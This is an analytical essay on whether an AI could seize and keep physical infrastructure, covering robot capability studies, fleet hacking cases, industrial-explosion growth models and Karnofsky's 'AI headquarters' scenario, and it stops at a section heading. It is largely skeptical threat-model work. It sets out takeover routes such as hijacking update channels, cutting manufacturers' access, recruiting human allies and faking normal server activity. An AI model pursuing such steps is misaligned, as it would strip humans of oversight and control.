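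Vision-language-action (VLA) models have made robots much less dependent on exact programming. Google's RT-2, from 2023, was trained on web images and text as well as robot recordings, and Zhu and Cai report that it performed better with new objects and instructions over 6,000 trials. OpenVLA, an openly available model from 2024, was trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes. But a VLA model may only turn the current image and instruction into a short movement, so a person or another system would have to decide, for example, that a pump needs replacing and notice if the new one leaks.

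### What the experiments found

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models' planning separately from motor skill. Researchers at Andon Labs, the company behind the AI-run shops, gave the models control of a wheeled robot similar to a vacuum cleaner and asked them to help deliver butter in an office. The robot's own software did the driving, while the models had to find the right package, notice that the person who wanted it had moved, and wait until somebody had picked it up.

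The best models scored 40 percent, while people operating the same robot averaged 95 percent, so the gap came from the models rather than the robot's wheels or camera. The models had the most trouble planning routes with several steps and understanding what people needed. Models with extra training in physical reasoning did no better than the rest. These scores date from October 2025, however, and every developer in the test has since released much stronger models.

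In Anthropic's Project Fetch, described in November 2025, eight employees with no robotics experience tried to get robot dogs to fetch a beach ball. They worked in two teams of four, only one of which could use Claude. The teams first used the manufacturer's controller, then had to connect their own computers to the dog, and finally had to program it to find and fetch the ball by itself. The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks, compared with six for the other team, and took about half as long on the tasks that both finished.

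Claude helped most with connecting to the unfamiliar robot and reading its sensors, which an AI would also have to do to take over a robot it had never used. Neither team got its robot dog to fetch the ball fully autonomously, and the team with Claude nearly drove its dog into the other team's table after telling it to go forward for five seconds without checking the distance. There was only one team on each side, so differences between the people could explain much of the result. The test also measured how well Claude helped people write programs, so it is weaker evidence of how well Claude could steer the dog alone.

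Newer VLA models can do some tasks that nobody trained them for. In April 2026 the start-up Physical Intelligence reported that its model π0.7 had used an air fryer to cook a sweet potato, although its training data contained only two loosely related air-fryer recordings. The model made a passable attempt alone and succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. A researcher at the company said that an early version of the test had a 5 percent success rate, and that half an hour of rewording the instructions raised it to 95 percent.

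This is the company's own account of a task it chose, so it doesn't give a success rate for unfamiliar jobs in general. But it suggests that an AI could direct robots through such jobs, because a language model could supply the step-by-step coaching and try different wordings. The AI would still need a way to tell which attempts had failed, which people in this experiment could do by looking.

### Is the missing part software or hands?

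If robots mainly lack good software, an AI could make millions of existing ones more useful by sending them a better program, but if they lack suitable hands, somebody has to build those first.

Yudkowsky and Soares think today's robots are limited more by software than by hardware, and point to fast progress from training robot controllers in simulation. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) makes this argument in the most detail. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion. Machines can do skilled work when a person controls them remotely. Remote manipulators have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s, and others have built underwater structures and performed surgery. Binder adds that amputees farm and weld with a prosthesis that has only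 two rigid hooks.

Binder also argues that an AI able to do every remote job could operate a robot, because jobs such as animation and mechanical engineering already require real-time control and spatial understanding. This inference seems hasty, because an animator works almost entirely by sight, and an AI could become an excellent one without learning to recognize a cross-threaded bolt by touch.

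Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the vacuum-cleaner maker iRobot, argued in September 2025 that humanoid robots lack the sense of touch they need for dexterity. In his essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he objected to companies' plans to teach robots manual skills from videos of people at work, because a video doesn't record what the worker's fingers feel. The human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including roughly 1,000 in each fingertip, and engineers have nothing comparable. They also lack a standard way to record touch, whereas researchers spent decades learning to process sound and images before AI mastered them. Brooks described an experiment in which a person took about four times as long to pick up and light a match after their fingertips were numbed.

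To replace a failed pump, a robot would have to switch off the power, close the valves on each side, drain the pump, unbolt it and lift it out. It would then have to clean the pipe ends, seat a new gasket, line up the new pump, start each bolt by hand and tighten them evenly. Finally, it would have to reconnect the wiring, open the valves and check for leaks.

One way to separate the two explanations is to have a good mechanic do the job through the robot, using only its cameras and grippers. If the mechanic succeeds, the hardware is adequate and better software could do the same. If the mechanic fails, no software will help until the robot is improved. People easily passed this kind of test with the butter robot, but delivering butter on wheels takes no dexterity.

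To replace the pump, a mechanic with a strong enough machine could probably close the valves and lift out the old unit remotely. The gasket and bolts would be harder, because people often start a bolt in a place they can't see, feeling for the thread and backing off when it catches. Some of Binder's examples support Brooks here, because many manipulators for radioactive material pass forces back to the operator's hands, and a hook's cable lets its user feel some of the load. Surgery is better evidence for Binder, since surgeons operated through robots for years with little or no sense of touch and learned to judge force by watching the tissue move.

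A robot can also use other measurements in place of some of its sense of touch. For example, a power driver can stop and reverse the bolt if it meets resistance too early. Some newer humanoids have pressure sensors in their fingertips. So Brooks's objection is partly about missing hardware and partly about missing data, which companies can collect.

Brooks is mainly asking whether humanoids can do useful work at a reasonable cost. An AI keeping itself running could accept much worse performance. The person with numb fingertips still lit the match, and taking eight hours instead of two to replace a pump hardly matters if a spare is running. Reliability matters more, because when a commercial robot drops a bolt into the machinery, its owner can call a technician, but an AI without human helpers would have to use the same robots to get the bolt out.

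Binder expects simple grippers to be able to do more once people stop designing workplaces for human hands. For example, a robot could easily replace a pump mounted on a sliding frame with quick-release couplings. New plants could be built this way, but an AI that seized existing robots would have to work with existing pumps, which were designed for human hands.

### When the owner hands over the fleet

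Owners already let AI direct large fleets of robots. In July 2025 Amazon announced that it had deployed its millionth warehouse robot, and that a new AI model called DeepFleet would route its robots and cut their travel time by 10 percent. The robots do very specialised work, mostly moving shelves and parcels around buildings designed for the purpose.

General AI agents may get similar access to many other devices. In August 2026 Anthropic previewed its Model Hardware Standard, a common way for agents to find and operate programmable equipment such as robotic arms and microscopes. Zhu and Cai note that the standard can give an agent a device's safety limits but can't check whether those limits are right. Some failures in the first trials still needed an expert who understood the physical problem. The standard mainly removes the work of writing new software for every device. That work was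 also much of what slowed the teams in Project Fetch.

As in a power or water plant, an AI that the owner has put in charge starts with far more access and knowledge than an intruder. It also has a maintenance crew, and people expect the robots to move. An intruder has to keep the owner from noticing, which is difficult with a stolen car driving down the street. The model that moved a robotic arm in Booz Allen's laboratory didn't have to keep control of the arm.

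If the owner revoked its AI's access to the fleet, the AI would have to break into the system like an outside attacker to keep control, but it would have the advantage of inside knowledge.

### Breaking into many robots at once

Security researchers keep finding serious weaknesses in commercial robots. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a flaw in several robot dogs and humanoids from the Chinese company Unitree. An attacker who got a device within Bluetooth range of one robot could take full control of it, and the infected robot could then infect others nearby.

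A weakness in the maker's servers can remove that obstacle. In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI robot vacuum with a game controller, used Claude to help work out how the machine communicated with the company. He found he could reach about 7,000 other people's vacuums around the world and see through their cameras. He hadn't meant to break into anything, and he reported the problem. DJI fixed it with automatic updates.

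DJI protected thousands of machines remotely, through the same connection that had exposed them. Most connected robots check the maker's servers for new software and accept only software that carries the maker's digital signature. An intruder who took over this update process could change the software on a whole fleet at once, but a maker that still controls the process can repair or disable the fleet just as quickly.

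Machines without central updates take longer to capture in large numbers and longer to repair. In 2015 two researchers showed that they could interfere with a Jeep's engine and brakes over the mobile network. Its maker had to recall 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners USB sticks to install the fix. The phone company Sprint provided the quickest protection by blocking the attack route on its network. An AI that controlled every robot's software might still lose control of the fleet if a company it had overlooked, such as a mobile network operator, cut off its access.

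Owners have started to worry about the maker's access too. In 2025 the Oslo transport operator Ruter tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong and found that the maker could access its battery and power controls for updates. In theory, Yutong could stop the bus from abroad, although Ruter could prevent this by removing the SIM card. An AI that stole machines would have reason to cut off the maker's access in the same way.

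But cutting the connection would also cut off the AI, unless the AI could run inside the machines. The largest language models need far more computing power than a robot can carry. A smaller model such as OpenVLA, with 7 billion parameters, can run on a single powerful graphics card, so a disconnected robot might keep performing familiar movements. It would have to handle anything unexpected without the much more capable planning model in the data centre. An AI could set up its own radio network for robots on one site, but the police could find the transmitters.

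Chinese companies supply about 80 percent of the world's small and medium civilian drones and their parts, according to an estimate by the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, cited in 최 (2026), *민간 드론 세계 80%, 中 '저고도 경제' 10년내 시장 규모 70조원*. A flaw in shared software could therefore affect a very large number of drones. But a person still has to charge most drones, carry them outside and switch them on. In the US, renting is already the dominant way to obtain transport and logistics robots, LiveNews.co.nz reports. The supplier of a rented robot usually has both a reason and a way to keep control of it.

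### Keeping the machines running, and keeping them

An AI that took control of robots would have to keep them charged. Unitree advertises about two hours of operation for its small G1 humanoid. If charging took one hour, each robot would be available two thirds of the time, provided it could find the charger and plug itself in. In one Butter-Bench run, the robot couldn't dock, and the model controlling it, an older version of Claude, wrote pages of increasingly frantic text as the battery ran down.

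Robots also break. Suppose that breakdowns happen at random, on average once every *m* hours of work, and that nobody repairs anything. A fleet that starts with *N* robots then has about

$$N e^{-t/m}$$

left after *t* hours. If *m* is 500, which is an invented figure, and the robots work 20 hours a day, half of them are out of action after 17 days. Only 14 percent are still working after 50 days. Robots that can take parts from broken ones would last longer, but they would run out of whichever part wears fastest.

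An AI with money might still have difficulty buying spare parts. According to Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят*, Elon Musk has said that almost every component of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, is new and has no established supply chain. Herger notes that production of the Jaguar model Waymo used for its previous fleet ended in December 2024. Parts for ordinary industrial arms are easier to get, though suppliers would presumably stop delivering to a site that an AI had seized.

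Driverless cars still depend on remote staff. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, notes that Waymo will need more remote operators as well as more cars. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dead traffic lights. The company said the cars had sent requests for staff to confirm what to do, faster than staff could answer them. An AI could do the staff's job if the phone network still worked. Liberal.gr reports that police officers and firefighters already sometimes have to deal with stalled Waymo cars. They would have little trouble recognising a stolen one.

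People can usually recapture a machine without fighting it. They can press an industrial robot's emergency stop or cut the power to the building, block a car with two lorries, or wait outside until a humanoid's battery runs out. A swarm of armed drones would be much more dangerous to approach, as the war in Ukraine has shown, but crews there have to build the drones, arm them and replace the ones they lose.

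Thieves can also lose the use of machines they physically hold. In 2022 Russian troops took farm equipment worth nearly $5 million from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol and drove some of it more than 1,000 kilometres to Chechnya. The dealer tracked the machines by GPS and locked them remotely, so the thieves couldn't start the combine harvesters. They were reportedly looking for someone to bypass the lock, and they could still sell the harvesters for parts.

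## Building automated factories

An AI that had seized robots would have to build replacements as they wore out. That would take factories, and the mines, steelworks, chip plants and power stations that supply them. Some researchers think AI and robots could run all of this and double its size every year or so, far faster than any large economy has ever grown.

The best-known outline of the idea is Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who call it a rough research note. They expect three stages. First, AI directs human workers. Then robots replace the workers and build more robots. The last stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines copy themselves in days or weeks, if such machines are possible.

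In the first stage, workers would carry phones or other devices with cameras and microphones. The AI would watch them, advise each person in real time, reorganise whole factories and coordinate large building projects. None of this needs new robots, so Davidson and Hadshar expect it to come early. The AI could also see the work as it happened, which is hard to do with hired strangers. But the workers would know they were taking orders from an AI, and the factory's owner would have agreed to the arrangement.

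In the second stage, a large set of factories would copy itself as a whole, rather than any single robot doing so. Some factories would make parts, others would make the machines that make the parts, and so on. Many of the robots might have a humanlike shape at first, because most existing equipment is designed for people.

### Could AI direction raise output tenfold?

Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI-directed human labour could increase physical output about tenfold. They multiply three factors to get 12, then round down.

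| Source of extra output | Factor | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run firms | 3 | Top firms are about three times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess at the effect of office workers changing jobs |

The factor for workers comes from the top of its range. In the two studies it is based on, a worker three standard deviations above the mean produced 1.6 times the average in one and 1.9 times in the other. If output follows a bell curve, only about one worker in 740 is that good, and for the factor to hold, AI advice would have to raise the average worker to that level. Advice helps someone who keeps choosing the wrong tool, but it helps less on an assembly line, where nobody can work faster than the line moves. In the laboratory trial with novices, it made no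 measurable difference.

The factor for firms looks weaker still. Damon Binder examines the same gap in the third part of a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). A US plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder attributes only about a third of that gap to things AI could copy, such as good management, and the rest to pricing, location and measurement error. That suggests a gain of roughly 15 percent, not 200 percent. Davidson and Hadshar compare the average with a more exceptional firm than Binder does, but this can't explain much of the difference. Firms also do well partly because they employ good workers, so multiplying the factors for workers and firms counts some of the gain twice.

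Moving office workers into manual jobs would double the manual workforce only if a country had as many office workers as manual ones and all of them were able and willing to switch. The new manual workers would also need machines. In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, running every plant every hour of the week raises the economy's maximum growth rate from 0.61 to 1.38 a year, which implies today's equipment could produce a little over twice as much as it does now. Tenfold output would therefore require building many more plants first.

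With more cautious factors of 1.5, 1.2 and 1.5, output would be 2.7 times as high. That would still be a very large gain, but it would happen only once, since people can't keep getting more efficient.

### How quickly factories could double themselves

Robots are different because factories can make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a rough doubling time by comparing the value factories produce with the value of their physical capital. They write that US manufacturing produced \$2.6bn of value in 2022 using \$5.4bn of physical capital, but both figures should be in trillions. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product*, official data published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, gives \$2.668 trillion of value added (output minus bought-in materials and services). CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which republishes official figures, gives \$5.464 trillion of fixed assets. The error doesn't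 change the estimated doubling time, because it affects both numbers equally.

If factories put everything they produced into new factories, they would replace their own value in

$$\frac{5.4}{2.6} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}.$$

This assumes that output stays constant, as if no new factory started work until all of them were finished. If each factory started work as soon as it was built and reinvested its output, the stock of factories would grow continuously and double in about 1.4 years (ln 2 × 2.1).

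Neither figure accounts for wear or labour costs. If a tenth of the capital wears out every year, the growth rate is 2.6/5.4 − 0.10 = 0.38 a year, and doubling takes 1.8 years. Davidson and Hadshar put labour at very roughly half of costs. FRED's *Wages and salaries* shows that manufacturers paid \$1.02 trillion in wages in 2022, or 38 percent of value added, so half is plausible once benefits are included. If replacing these workers with robots cost as much as the workers' wages, only about \$1.6 trillion would be left to reinvest.

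| Assumption | Doubling time |
| --- | --- |
| Output stays constant | 2.1 years |
| New factories start work immediately | 1.4 years |
| They do, and a tenth of all capital wears out each year | 1.8 years |
| The same, and replacing workers costs as much as their wages | 3.5 years |

Davidson and Hadshar think other corrections more than make up for this. Robots could work at night, and superhuman management might make factories two to four times as productive. They estimate a year or less by this method. They are less sure of the overall figure, which they give as "on the order of a year" in the main text and a few years at the end of an appendix.

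A bigger problem is that only a small part of American manufacturing makes the machinery needed for new factories. According to CEIC's figures, machinery makers held only 6 percent of the capital in 2022, less than the makers of food, drink and tobacco. Factories also buy ore, electricity and transport from industries whose mines, power stations and lorries aren't counted in the \$5.4 trillion. Unless those industries grew too, the new factories wouldn't have the supplies to run.

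Growth could also speed up as people or AIs learned to build robots more cheaply. Judging from other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, and that the first three take a year each. The next three then take 18 months in total, the three after that take nine months, and so on:

$$3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + \dots = 6 \text{ years}.$$

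The number of robots would become infinite in year six, so the trend has to break before then. Coefficient Giving's earlier report *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* lists this kind of result among the objections to such models. Davidson and Hadshar base one limit on animals. They think machines might eventually double their numbers as fast as rats, which take about six weeks, or fruit flies, which take days. They also extend the learning trend until robots use 5 percent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and with the fastest learning rate they get a doubling time of less than a second. That figure is so implausible that the method isn't good evidence for doubling times of days or weeks either.

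### An economy that builds only itself

Binder replaces the single ratio with a model of the whole economy, and deliberately assumes no new technology apart from AI that can do human work. He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used them to project how much steel the US would need in 1950, to within a couple of percentage points.

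A made-up economy shows how the method works. Its only product serves as material, machine and building. Each dollar of yearly output requires 75 cents of installed capital and uses up 50 cents of materials and 5 cents of repairs. The remaining 45 cents can go to new capital, so the economy can grow at a rate of 0.45/0.75 = 0.6 a year and double in about 1.2 years.

The full model does this for hundreds of industries at once. If *x* lists the yearly output of each industry, then

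$$x = Ax + Dx + gBx.$$

Here *A* is the material each industry uses up, *D* is what it needs to replace worn-out capital, *B* is the capital it must have installed, and *g* is the growth rate. The equation balances at one growth rate, with a particular mix of industries. That growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain if it reinvests everything.

Binder models the 2017 US economy as 402 industries and finds that, if fully automated, it could double its output roughly every year. With construction delays, doubling would still take well under two years. The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, which uses 398 of these industries, shows how each cost changes the result. The figures below assume that all plants run around the clock, with realistic breaks for maintenance.

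| Costs included so far | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None, with free labour | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Poorer ores and the switch from fossil fuels | 0.70 | 12 months |
| Construction and delivery delays | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consuming part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

In this economy, machinery would rise from about 1 percent of output to 17 percent, and construction from 5 to nearly 20 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent, because most of the effort would go into buildings, metals and machines. The economy also wouldn't need customers. When one reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* asked who would be buying a car every other day, another replied that somebody building factories on an alien planet wouldn't need the local animals to want the products. Human owners would still need some reason,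 such as an arms race, to build so many factories.

Binder found similar results for other rich countries. When he left out delays and the cost of robots, most of those he checked had doubling times between 1.0 and 1.8 years, with Germany the slowest. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he lets the economy change its methods, and the doubling time falls to four to eight months. Some of the changes are easy to accept, such as not building offices for people who no longer work there. Others are more speculative, such as returning parts of the economy to methods from 1947. American factories used more workers and less machinery at that time, which might work better if labour became almost free.

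The tables are much stronger evidence than a single ratio, but the data on capital cover only about 70 broad groups, not all 402 industries, and each industry gets the average for its group. In the model, a chip plant therefore needs as much capital per dollar of output as other electronics factories. The model also treats the US as a closed economy, as if Americans could use American methods to make everything they now import.

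### Starting from today's economy

The yearly doubling applies only once most of the economy makes machines and materials for its own growth. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates how long that shift would take, assuming that a planner decides what every industry should build and that people keep consuming as much as they do now.

Production of machinery and metals doubles within months, because these sectors start small and the planner puts almost everything into them. Electricity production grows slowest, because the sector is already large and power stations take a lot of capital. Binder uses electricity production as the best single measure of the whole economy. It doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3 if half of output is saved and construction delays average six months. With lower savings and longer delays, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

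In the model, more than 20 million robots are built by about the fourth year. If around 100,000 full-size humanoids exist by the end of 2026, as recent sales and this year's forecast imply, their number would have to double about every six months to reach that total. Davidson and Hadshar note that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars doubled about every two years when demand was high. The number of robots might grow faster than that if each robot could do any job, but it would have to double about four times as fast.

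Seizing the rest of the economy for materials would hardly help. Binder lets the planner demolish existing buildings and machines and reuse their parts, but this saves a few months at most, even with unrealistically little waste. Much of the existing capital is housing, which can't be used to make steel.

A small initial investment delays a robot economy less than one might expect. In a simpler model, investors put 13 percent of US output into a separate robot economy each year, and it matches the ordinary economy after about five years. If they put in only 0.1 percent, it takes about twelve years. Growth is exponential, so at a rate of 0.6 a year, starting ten times smaller adds about ln(10)/0.6, or 3.8 years.

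Even so, this route may still be impractical for an AI acting alone. 0.1 percent of US output is about \$30 billion a year, and the model assumes that every industry can shrink to any size. In reality, nobody can build a thousandth of a modern chip plant for a thousandth of the price. A small robot economy would have to buy chips, bearings and many other goods from people until it was big enough to make them, and those suppliers could stop selling to it.

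### The six-week robot

If a robot costs \$30,000 and replaces a worker who costs \$30 an hour, day and night, Binder calculates that it pays for itself in six weeks:

$$\frac{30{,}000}{30 \times 24 \times 7} \approx 6 \text{ weeks}.$$

The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the robot does a person's work in every hour of the week, which makes it equal to 4.2 people on 40-hour weeks. This requires enough useful work to keep it busy day and night, and a robot that never stops to charge, breaks down or works more slowly than a person. The calculation also leaves out electricity, repairs and the computers that control the robot.

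| Price | Work done | Time to pay for itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| \$30,000 | 168 hours a week at human speed | 6 weeks |
| \$30,000 | 40 hours a week at human speed | 25 weeks |
| \$30,000 | 112 hours a week at half human speed | 18 weeks |
| \$100,000 | 112 hours a week at half human speed | 60 weeks |

The 112 hours allow for one hour of charging after every two hours of work. Even a payback time of 60 weeks would make a robot an excellent investment for a factory owner. But the \$30 wage is today's, and it would fall once robots became common.

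The time a robot takes to pay for itself also differs from the time it takes the number of robots to double. Davidson and Hadshar start with a \$100,000 robot that does \$240,000 of work a year and could pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory's owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, the owner would have to recover the cost of new factories in one year. Davidson and Hadshar account for this and the cost of building quickly by lengthening their estimate to one or two years. They then shorten it to about a year because AI would replace expensive engineers and managers.

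Binder's growth rate doesn't depend much on the six weeks, because robots are a small part of the economy he models. But he overstates the point when he writes that even a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. In his table in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, that increase cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, so over five years the economy would grow tenfold instead of about fiftyfold.

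Computers could be the more expensive part. Binder assumes that one server costing \$425,000, including its share of the data centre, can replace about 130 workers. That number relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. If replacing each worker took 100 times as much computing, a server would replace only about one person. Binder tests only a tenfold increase. He expects the cost of running AI to keep falling, as it has so far.

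### Buildings, machine tools and chips

Most factories take one or two years to build. Delays hurt a fast-growing economy more than a slow one, because its machines could have multiplied in the meantime. If capital could grow at rate *a* without delays, and all new capital takes *L* years to start work, the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* shows that the actual growth rate *g* satisfies

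$$g = a e^{-gL}.$$

When *a* is 0.79, a one-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17, a two-year delay to 22 months, and a five-year delay to nearly three years. Slow construction therefore wouldn't stop the growth, even if every machine took as long to build as a large power station.

Binder thinks robot crews could finish factories in three to six months, and gives Tesla's Shanghai plant, which took 168 days, as today's best practice. That plant had the local government's enthusiastic support. His separate estimates of delays for each industry exclude all time spent on permits and in queues. If a customer waits three years for a transformer that takes a few months to make, he counts only the months. Excluding queues is reasonable for a mature robot economy, which could build more transformer factories, but customers would still face them in the early years.

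Machine tools, the machines that cut and shape parts for other machines, would be scarce at the start, as Binder acknowledges. His model of the transition divides the economy into only 71 groups, so a surplus of tractors can hide a shortage of precision grinders. A tractor factory can't simply switch to making grinders, because it would first need grinders of its own.

Chips may be even harder. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that advanced chip production could be the main bottleneck. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that the economy could make up for long lead times by producing more. He added that he hadn't investigated this in detail, and that the problem might be hidden inside a larger sector. The reader answered that the outcome depends on whether money can speed up a very complex industry, and that chips might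 hold back the fourth doubling even if they didn't hold back the first.

The reader's argument is stronger, because an industry's share of spending is weak evidence of what happens when its product runs out. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and it depends on thousands of specialised suppliers. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chips would be much easier to make in large numbers. An economy could run on those if its AI didn't need the best hardware, but it would use more electricity for the same work.

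Raw materials are a smaller obstacle in the model, since mining is only about 1 percent of output. Oil is the exception, because Binder expects cheap reserves to run out after the economy has grown severalfold. Binder thinks replacing fossil fuels could lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

### The task that only people can do

Binder argues that if robots could do nearly every task in a factory, the few they couldn't do would matter little at first. If people must still do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 can move to that one, so production can grow twentyfold before it needs more people. If production doubles every year, this takes a little over four years, and he expects somebody to have automated the last task by then.

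The calculation requires every worker to be able and willing to do the remaining task. If people are needed for a share *h* of the work, and a share *q* of the workforce can do it, production can grow only by a factor of

$$\frac{q}{h}.$$

This gives Binder's limit of 20 when *h* is 5 percent and *q* is 100 percent. If only a quarter of the workforce can do the task, the limit is five. If only the 5 percent who already do the task can do it, production can't grow until they train others. Almost anyone could take over packing boxes, but not aligning the optics in a chip-printing machine.

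Adding people also can't shorten a task that other work has to wait for. Suppose a machine takes 100 hours to build, five of which need a person. If robots do the other 95 hours of work ten times faster, the machine takes 14.5 hours. If they work 100 times faster, it still takes about six hours, five of them for the person's work. A factory could build many machines at once, but it would again have to find more people with the right skill.

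Economists call such tasks weak links. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that weak links would limit an AI growth explosion. Their draft, which they describe as very preliminary, studies automation in major US sectors. In their account, automating a task doesn't raise productivity immediately. The gain comes later because machines' productivity grows faster than people's, by at least 3 percentage points a year in the sectors they studied. As machines improve, the tasks left to people increasingly limit total output.

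Binder agrees that services such as babysitting will become expensive compared with goods, but points out that a robot economy doesn't need babysitters to make steel. A weak link slows the growth he describes only if it is in the chain that produces machines, energy and computers. The evidence in Jones and Tonetti also comes from a period when machines could never replace the whole workforce, so it can't show what would happen if they did. It still gives economists some reason to expect slower growth, because automation has been taking tasks from people for over a century, and people have always had enough tasks left to keep growth modest.

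Growing twentyfold wouldn't be enough for an AI that wanted to do without people. If people still did the last 5 percent of the work, they could stop the factories by staying at home, however large the factories became. An economist can ignore that 5 percent for a few years because the workers will presumably want to be paid, but the AI can't if the workers would rather see it shut down.

### Slow adoption and the law

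Factory owners don't adopt a technology as soon as it works. They have to trust it, find the money and decide what to do with machines that still have years of use left. Binder argues that slow adoption would delay an industrial explosion but not prevent it. He thinks a few years' delay makes little difference because nobody knows whether sufficiently capable AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. He also notes that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet.

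That is a good reply to the claim that the growth will never happen. It is less helpful for judging whether an AI could use the growth to overpower people, because a few years of visible building would give them time to notice and change their minds. Installing robots in a steelworks also takes longer than starting to use a chatbot, which people can do in an afternoon.

Binder argues that even if some governments banned the robots, "someone would say yes". In his view, if one US state bans them, the factories will go to another, and if one country bans them, its rivals will pull ahead. He thinks even an agreement between the US and China would fail unless they could stop every other country from importing or developing the technology.

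His conclusion is plausible, but a country that allows the growth would still need the machines. If only a few companies make advanced chips and the tools to produce them, the countries where those companies are based could withhold both from everyone else for years. That bottleneck would slow the growth and make a ban easier to enforce, though a permissive country with its own chip industry would be much harder to stop.

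### Who would command the factories

Both estimates assume AI that can do all the relevant work. Binder assumes AI that can do any cognitive job at a competitive cost, and expects it to be able to operate robots too. He grants that current systems aren't close to this. Davidson and Hadshar assume that AI can move a robot as skilfully as people move their own bodies. If AI could do only nine tenths of the work, the economy's growth rate would still depend on human labour, and cutting the figures in the tables above by a tenth would not account for that.

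They also assume that the owners allow the factories to be built. The planner in Binder's model never has to buy land from somebody who refuses to sell. Investors provide the money because they expect to keep the profits, and governments permit the factories because they want the goods or the weapons. Binder worries mostly about what governments would do with such an economy. If two rival countries each doubled their output every year, one with a two-year lead would produce four times as much as the other, and rulers who no longer needed taxpayers or soldiers could ignore their citizens. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill also ask whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world.

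Davidson and Hadshar also write that many routes to AI takeover involve an AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Their doubling times are estimates of how soon that infrastructure could exist. A hired manager couldn't keep a factory if its owner objected, and the doubling times don't show that an AI running one could.

Who controls the factories would affect how fast the economy grows, though. In Binder's table, the doubling time rises from 14 to 26 months when people consume part of the output. An AI that didn't care about feeding or housing anyone could reinvest that part too. If it started with as many factories as the human owners, it would have about four times as many as they did after five years. But it would first have to get that many factories, and the human owners would consume only part of a very large output and could spend the rest on keeping control.

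## Combining the routes and holding out against opposition

An AI trying to acquire and keep its own factories would have to combine several routes. It might earn money online, pay people to sign leases, break into networks and then buy robots. Karnofsky describes one such combination in an appendix to his Cold Takes essay.

### The "AI headquarters"

In Karnofsky's scenario, most of the AIs run in a few places that people could attack or switch off once they understood what was happening. The AIs therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers, do research, and build robots and military equipment without interference. He describes some of the steps and assumes others.

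| Step | What Karnofsky says | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Many copies | A developer can run several hundred million | Specified, using two guessed numbers |
| Cooperation | The copies work together against people | Assumed, as the stated premise of the essay |
| Human allies | AIs offer them inventions, money or good treatment later, or threaten them | Methods specified, numbers and loyalty left open |
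| Property | Allies rent servers and buy land in their own names | Specified |
| Protected servers | AIs use security holes to fake the signs of normal work on a company's computers | Specified in outline, but that the fakery lasts is assumed |
| Factories | The headquarters earns money, expands and builds more | Left open |
| Enough force to resist attack | People hesitate to attack, as they do with many small countries | Assumed |
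| Victory | AIs elsewhere join in, and the headquarters outgrows its opponents | Assumed |

Karnofsky calls all this speculative and says his main worry doesn't depend on any particular plan. The details could change, since an AI that couldn't rent a warehouse might find a friendly landowner instead. But most other plans would also need the steps marked "assumed", so his worry depends more on those.

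Karnofsky writes that a relatively modest amount of property that is "safe from shutdown" could house a huge population of AIs, which could then recruit people, make money and develop weapons. But if nobody can shut a property down, the AI already has durable control of it, so the argument assumes a small amount of that control at the start instead of explaining how an AI would get from physical effects to durable control.

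The headquarters is safe at first because nobody knows what it is, and later because attacking it would lead to unacceptable losses. For a period in between, people may be able to see that it is dangerous and still be able to destroy it without heavy losses.

Countries that try to build nuclear weapons go through a similar dangerous period. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, before either could produce material for a bomb. In 1994 the US considered bombing North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon but held back, partly because North Korea could have shelled Seoul in return. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. Its artillery had helped protect it until then, and an AI might likewise need some other protection before it started to look threatening.

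Karnofsky answers that the threat might stay unclear. People would see that the AIs at the headquarters wanted independence, were collecting resources and sometimes behaved unethically, but might not see how much they had built. Governments have ignored clearer warnings. But closing a warehouse takes much less justification than bombing another country, and a court can do it because of a false name on the lease.

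### If people have already handed over the machines

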